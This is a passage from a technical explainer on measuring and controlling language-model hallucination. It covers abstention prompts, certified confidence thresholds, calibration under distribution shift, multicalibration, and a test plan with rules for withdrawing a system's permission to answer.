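At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy at 39 percent, but its hallucination rate was 81 percent, so it answered about 49 percent of all questions wrongly and had a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16 percent right, but its hallucination rate of 26 percent gave it a better net score, about −6.

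Models have improved greatly since then. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads as of December 2026, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the gain since launch. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions are almost identical, so the models probably did not do well by memorizing the public ones.

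The leader's two figures imply that it answers about 12 percent of all questions wrongly and leaves about 9 percent unanswered or only partly right. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57 percent, although only about 13 percent of its definite answers are wrong. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent, followed by the small model LFM3-1.7B at 8 percent. A low rate does not show that a model knows much, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero.

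The leader's net score also depends on the penalty for errors. With the same answers, the leader would score about 43 if each error deducted 3 points and about −29 if each deducted 9, although it might abstain more if told of the higher penalty. The published net score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model when errors are that harmful to the user.

### Prompting a model to abstain

A user who cannot retrain a model can describe the stakes in the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asks for a stated confidence, gives the points for each outcome, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. In the main experiment, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) >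 0.4, which means p must be above 70 percent.

A model can have a low error rate simply because it abstains often, so Zong and colleagues made each model give its best guess after every abstention. This let them count the errors it had withheld and the right answers it had still given. The questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts.

| | Error rate, plain question | Coverage, I-CALM | Error rate, I-CALM | Errors withheld | Right answers kept |
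|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% | 70.6% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% |

The models abstained much more often on questions they would have got wrong than on questions they would have got right, so the prompt did more than make them cautious. A simpler instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure had very different effects across models. Gemini still answered 70 percent of the questions, but GPT-5 mini answered only 29 percent and Llama 0.2 percent.

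Applying an external threshold to the models' stated confidence was a strong alternative to I-CALM. At the same coverage, the error rate with the threshold was lower than with I-CALM for GPT-5 mini (32.3 percent), slightly higher for Gemini (33.0 percent) and clearly higher for Llama (57.1 percent).

All three models still answered too often under the announced scoring. Their answers averaged 0.29, 0.36 and −0.03 points, whereas abstaining would have earned 0.4 each time. The prompt improved the models' choice of which questions to answer, but they did not apply the 70 percent threshold that the points implied.

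Each part of the prompt had a separate effect on GPT-5 mini. Without the points, its coverage rose to 76 percent and its error rate to 43 percent. Without the principles, coverage was 68 percent and the error rate was 42 percent. When the prompt did not ask for a confidence, coverage fell to 25 percent, and the model withheld many right answers along with the wrong ones.

Zong and colleagues also found that GPT-5 mini reacted far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 should move the threshold for answering from 70 to 99.4 percent, but it had relatively little effect. In theory, a penalty for errors and a suitable reward for abstaining lead to the same choices, and Kalai and colleagues found similar results with both in a small check. But if models respond much better to rewards, test designers who adopt the proposal to state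 thresholds should probably word them as rewards for abstaining.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold applied outside the model doesn't rely on the model to follow instructions, but someone has to choose it. One method is to test several thresholds on questions with known answers and keep the loosest one with an acceptable error rate. However, a threshold can meet that standard by chance, and testing more thresholds makes this more likely.

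Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use a method called CIC. The user picks a maximum error rate α and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails.

1. Fix a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at any results.
2. Run the system on a calibration set, and record each answer's confidence and whether it was right.
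3. For each threshold, count the accepted answers, n, and the share of them that are wrong.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate that fails with a probability of at most δ/K.
5. Use the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than α. If there is none, report that the target is out of reach.

The simpler of the two bounds they offer comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n).

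The other, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the highest error rate that would still have at least a δ/K probability of producing so few errors. It takes a computer to calculate but is usually tighter. Here is an invented example with 2,000 calibration questions, five thresholds, α = 10 percent and δ = 5 percent, so each bound may fail with a probability of 1 percent.

| Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Hoeffding bound | Clopper–Pearson bound |
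|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 | 3% | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| 800 | 32 | 4% | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| 1,200 | 72 | 6% | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,600 | 144 | 9% | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 18.4% | 17.0% |

Based on the observed error rates alone, one would accept 1,600 answers. The Clopper–Pearson bound allows 1,200 and the Hoeffding bound 800. The strictest threshold has the lowest observed error rate but fails the Hoeffding test because 400 answers are too few for that bound.

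Each of the five bounds has at most a 1 percent chance of being too low. Adding these chances shows that all five bounds hold with a probability of at least 95 percent. In that case, any threshold whose bound is below 10 percent has a true error rate below 10 percent, however the user chose among them. The confidence scores needn't be calibrated, since the method uses them only to rank the answers. But a poor ranking reduces the number of answers the system can give, and there may be no acceptable threshold.

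Dong and Shinnou tested seven models on two question sets, randomly splitting each set into calibration and test questions 100 times. They measured uncertainty by how much ten sampled answers varied in meaning. The results here use the Clopper–Pearson bound and cover two of the models on multiple-choice commonsense questions. Without abstaining, Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8 percent wrong and Vicuna-13B 34.7 percent.

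| Maximum error rate | Qwen: actual error rate | Qwen: coverage | Vicuna: actual error rate | Vicuna: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4% | 66% | 5.5% | 4% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 87% | 7.1% | 13% |
| 15% | 14.1% | 96% | 13.5% | 47% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 100% | 18.5% | 65% |

For Vicuna with a 5 percent error limit, the method found no threshold in 86 of the 100 divisions. In the other 14, the actual error rate averaged 5.5 percent. This can happen because the guarantee covers all runs of the procedure, including those that find no threshold. If the method rarely finds one, it may succeed only when the calibration questions are unusually favourable. A threshold found only after several failed attempts with new data is therefore not trustworthy.

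The proof also does not strictly cover the experiments, which allow each bound to fail with probability δ instead of the theorem's δ/K and try every confidence value in the calibration set as a threshold. Dong and Shinnou justify this by arguing that the error rate moves almost steadily in one direction as the threshold changes.

Strict error targets require a lot of data. Certifying an error rate of at most 1 percent with 95 percent probability, using a single threshold fixed in advance, takes at least 299 accepted answers, even if all of them are correct.

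The guarantee limits the average error rate among accepted answers, so it can allow answers that the threshold rule would reject, as the manager's 25 percent cap did. It also depends on what counts as an error in the calibration set. For the open-ended trivia questions, a program marked an answer correct if it was similar enough to the reference answer, so the guarantee covers errors by that measure. The guarantee holds only if later questions come from the same source as the calibration questions.

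## Testing whether confidence survives a change of conditions

An abstention threshold that keeps the error rate below 10 percent on one set of questions can allow a much higher error rate on another. The guarantee from Dong and Shinnou no longer applies if people start asking different kinds of questions, because it assumes that the calibration questions and later ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the combined set is equally likely.

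Suppose a company uses a model to answer customers and accepts only the answers whose confidence is above a threshold. Accepted answers are right 95 percent of the time for common products and 65 percent of the time for rare ones. In the calibration set, 90 percent of accepted answers concern common products, so 8 percent of accepted answers are wrong. After a sale of old stock, half of the accepted answers concern rare products, and the error rate rises to 20 percent even though the model and the threshold haven't changed.

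The company can allow for this shift if it knows the new mix. It gives each calibration answer about a rare product a weight of 5 and each answer about a common one a weight of 5/9, then chooses the threshold again. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for such reweighting. Accuracy on each kind of question must stay the same, and the calibration set must cover every kind that occurs in use. A product launched after the model's training breaks the second condition and perhaps the first. The company learned the relation between confidence and accuracy from old questions, so it needs marked answers to the new ones to find out how that relation has changed.

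Researchers documented the problem before today's chatbots existed. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) found that image classifiers calibrated by temperature scaling on ordinary images became much less calibrated as the test images became more distorted. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) reported that answers with 60 percent confidence were right about 80 percent of the time on text like the model's training data and 45 percent on other text.

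A correction carried over from other data can even be worse than none. One method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) corrects token probabilities using the agreement between a model's answers. It was well calibrated on familiar data, but it did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when it was carried over from one set of maths problems to another.

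Thresholds can also become too strict. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), thresholds set on MMLU accepted none of the Qwen and Gemma models' answers on ARC, another multiple-choice test. Choosing a new threshold requires graded answers from the new source, and 25 are too few for any threshold to meet a 10 percent limit on the error rate. Even if all 25 are correct, the 95 percent upper bound is 11 percent.

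### An abstention rule moved from TriviaQA to Natural Questions

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) fitted an abstention rule on trivia questions from TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The model, Qwen3-14B, answered from memory. For a threshold t, a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and abstaining earned nothing. This scoring is the threshold rule from the last section with every score multiplied by 1 − t.

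They compared two ways of estimating the chance that an answer is right. The first, a filter, has the original model label its own proposed answer "True" or "False", and uses Platt scaling to turn the relative probabilities of those two words into a confidence. The second, a selector, works the same way but uses a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 marked answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Both methods used another 500 TriviaQA questions to fit the scaling.

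The test used 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 questions from Natural Questions, with thresholds of 65 and 85 percent. The table combines results from both thresholds and, for the selector, from three training runs.

| | TriviaQA: coverage | Error rate among answers | Score | Natural Questions: coverage | Error rate among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
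| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. On Natural Questions, both rules abstained more often, so confidence fell on the new questions, but not by enough. With the 65 percent threshold, the filter's accepted answers were right 77 percent of the time on TriviaQA and 37 percent on Natural Questions. The selector's were right 84 and 54 percent of the time, and on Natural Questions both rules scored worse than never answering.

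The selector's ranking of answers held up better than its probabilities. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.79, while the filter's fell from 0.78 to 0.65. Fitting a new curve to some marked Natural Questions might therefore have made the selector useful again, but Terven and colleagues did not try this. They did train the answering model to abstain, using four versions of reinforcement learning, but all four resulting models scored below zero on Natural Questions. Calibration after RLCR training was also much worse on unfamiliar questions.

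The error rates on Natural Questions are probably too high, because the marking program accepted only answers that matched a listed answer. A review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that the program had marked wrong, 19 of them on Natural Questions. Correcting those marks raised the selector's score on Natural Questions to −0.004 (95 percent interval −0.015 to 0.006). So the selector may have been no worse than abstaining, but there is still no evidence that it was better. The study covers one model and one pair of question sets.

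### The same questions with buried evidence

Conditions can also change while the questions stay the same. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six frontier models 41 questions about an invented collection of finance and insurance documents. In the clean condition, the models could search only the documents that contained the answer. In the buried condition, they had to find those documents in the full collection. Each model answered every question three times in each condition and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

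The last two columns cover only the answers with a stated confidence of at least 90 in the buried condition.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, buried | Mean confidence at 90 or above | Accuracy at 90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 79% | 98% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89% | 80% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87% | 74% | 94% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 67% | 99% | 80% |
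| Muse Spark 1.2 | 83% | 74% | 97% | 78% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence and was right about 82 percent of the time. The gap was 16 points in the clean condition and 17 in the buried one, so burying the evidence did not cause it. The model stated at least 90 percent confidence for all 123 of its clean answers and for 118 of its buried ones, so its confidence hardly changed when the task became harder.

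Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy fell by 13 points, but its confidence fell too. It gave 76 answers with at least 90 percent confidence, down from 105, and the accuracy of those answers fell only from 95 to 93 percent. All ten answers it gave with less than 60 percent confidence were wrong. A 90 percent confidence threshold would still have worked for this model. For Muse Spark 1.2, the accuracy of answers at or above that threshold fell from 86 to 78 percent.

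Across the six models, 72 percent of the wrong answers given with a stated confidence in the buried condition were at 80 or above (120 of 167). This share is high partly because the models seldom state low confidence, so it does not measure calibration by itself. Sánchez's tables also allow a more direct comparison of confidence with accuracy. The models gave 659 answers at 80 or above, with an average confidence of 95 percent. If that confidence were well calibrated, about 5 percent of these answers would have been wrong, but 18 percent were.

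Marking is again a weakness, because the program rejected some right answers for their wording. Under a provisional regrading, the 72 percent falls to about 50. Two questions were also faulty, and without them the drop in accuracy from clean to buried evidence is statistically clear only for Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sánchez concludes that many confident errors remain however one marks the answers, but that their exact share is uncertain.

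### Groups that an average hides

Suppose the company's system assigns 80 percent confidence to every answer, and half the questions are about common products and half about rare ones. It is right 95 percent of the time for common products and 65 percent for rare ones, so it is calibrated overall. But customers asking about rare products get 35 wrong answers in 100, not the 20 that its confidence implies. If most questions are later about rare products, the system will be overconfident overall.

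Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined a model's answers to computer security questions for which a corrected confidence score lay between 70 and 80 percent. The average confidence was 76.1 percent and the accuracy was 74.7 percent. But the model was right only 50.0 percent of the time when its written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6 percent of the time otherwise, even though the average confidence was about 76 percent in both groups. Fedorova et al. chose this case as an illustration, and it involves fewer than 100 answers, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance alone.

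Groups can also be defined by language or by how a search ended. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) studied eight model families and more than 100 languages, and found systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages. In Sánchez's buried condition, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 88 percent of the answers it gave freely, but only 44 percent of those it had to give after using up its search budget. A company can check the language of a question, or whether the search budget ran out, before it decides whether to show the answer.

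### Multicalibration and its cost

Multicalibration requires a system to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. For each group g and each confidence p, the condition is

P(correct | confidence = p, question in g) = p.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. It resembles Dawid's test sets, which a tester may choose freely, but here someone has to list the groups in advance. The list matters because errors can cancel even when every listed group looks fine. Suppose a system always states 80 percent and has these accuracies on four equally common kinds of question:

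| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 95% | 65% |
| Law | 65% | 95% |

Accuracy is 80 percent for medicine, for law, for English and for Spanish, so the system is multicalibrated for those four groups, but its confidence is still off by 15 points on every question. The error would show up only if the list of groups included a combination such as medical questions in Spanish.

The method that Fedorova and colleagues use corrects one group at a time:

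1. For each group and each stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy on marked answers.
2. Multiply the squared gap by the share of all answers affected, and pick the case with the largest result.
3. Replace the confidence in that case with the measured accuracy.
4. Repeat, because a correction to one group can disturb another that overlaps with it, and stop when every group is within a tolerance. Small groups get a wider tolerance.

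Each correction lowers the Brier score by the amount calculated in the second step, so the process cannot go on forever. For the company's system, the first correction raises confidence from 80 to 95 percent for common products and lowers the score from 0.160 to 0.149. The second reduces confidence from 80 to 65 percent for rare products and lowers the score to 0.138. Unlike a single recalibration curve, these corrections can improve discrimination, because they separate answers that had the same confidence.

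Fedorova and colleagues tested corrections to Qwen3-8B's confidence in its answers to four sets of questions. On MMLU, the Brier score was 0.137 with one correction for all questions, 0.127 with separate corrections by topic, and 0.112 when they also grouped answers by features of the written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Adding these groups lowered the score on all four sets, by 4.5 to 15 percent compared with topics alone. Corrections based only on reasoning also improved calibration within topics, so some errors seem to depend more on how the model reasoned than on the subject. Each set of corrections still worked best on the questions used to fit it.

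The main difficulty is getting enough marked data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures error as the worst group's ECE multiplied by that group's share of all questions. Keeping this error below ε takes about 1/ε³ examples for multicalibration, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε², because a system can achieve it by stating its overall accuracy every time. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many examples for multicalibration, compared with four times as many for ordinary calibration.

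With a fixed list of groups, the requirement stays proportional to 1/ε² but can still be large. Ten overlapping groups can divide the questions into up to 1,024 combinations, and the simplest method estimates accuracy separately for each one. It is therefore better to start with a few groups where errors would do the most harm.

### A test plan

Someone who must decide whether a system may answer without supervision can test it under changed conditions before use and keep testing it afterwards.

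1. **Hold out whole topics.** Fit the confidence curve and the threshold on all topics but one, test them on the topic left out, and repeat for each topic. Randomly chosen test questions resemble the calibration questions too closely to reveal the weaker link between confidence and accuracy that Yax and colleagues found on unfamiliar topics. The result for the worst topic is the best guide to a topic nobody has tested.

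2. **Vary difficulty and evidence separately.** The two can have different effects. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success at computer tasks before starting. On a harder set of tasks, the success rate of one small model, Tmax-9B, fell from 55 to 32 percent, but its overconfidence grew only from 22 to 24 points. Its confidence was far too high on both sets but did fall with difficulty. For a system that reads documents, the same questions should be asked with the right document alone, with many irrelevant ones added, and with the right one missing. In the last case the system should abstain.

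3. **Check groups separately.** List the groups before seeing results, and report coverage, error rate and calibration for each. To certify a 10 percent limit with 95 percent probability, each group needs at least 29 accepted answers of its own. A group with too little data should not inherit the overall result. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a system with a separate certified threshold for each known kind of input and a stricter one for inputs it does not recognize.

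4. **Keep scoring in use.** Mark a random sample of accepted answers every week, and a smaller sample of withheld ones to see whether the threshold has become too strict. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested several ways of controlling errors on changing streams of questions. On medical exam questions with a 20 percent limit, two methods with fixed calibration broke the limit in all ten runs. The paper's own method, designed to remain valid throughout use, kept within its limits in every run of all sixteen test settings.

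5. **Decide in advance what result withdraws permission to answer.** Otherwise it is easy to explain away a bad week. The rule should state the size of the sample, the number of errors that stops the system, and who can restart it. A new model version, prompt or document collection should also suspend permission until the system passes the tests again.

The number of errors that stops the system in the last step must be chosen carefully, because frequent checks produce false alarms. Suppose the company expects 5 percent of accepted answers to be wrong, checks 100 of them each week, and stops the system if more than 10 are wrong. A system working as expected has a 1.1 percent chance of being stopped in any one week, but a 45 percent chance of being stopped at least once in a year. If the company raises the limit and stops the system at 14 errors, the yearly chance of a false alarm falls to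 about 2 percent. If the true error rate rises to 20 percent, as it did after the sale of old stock, this higher limit still has a 95 percent chance of stopping the system in the first full week.
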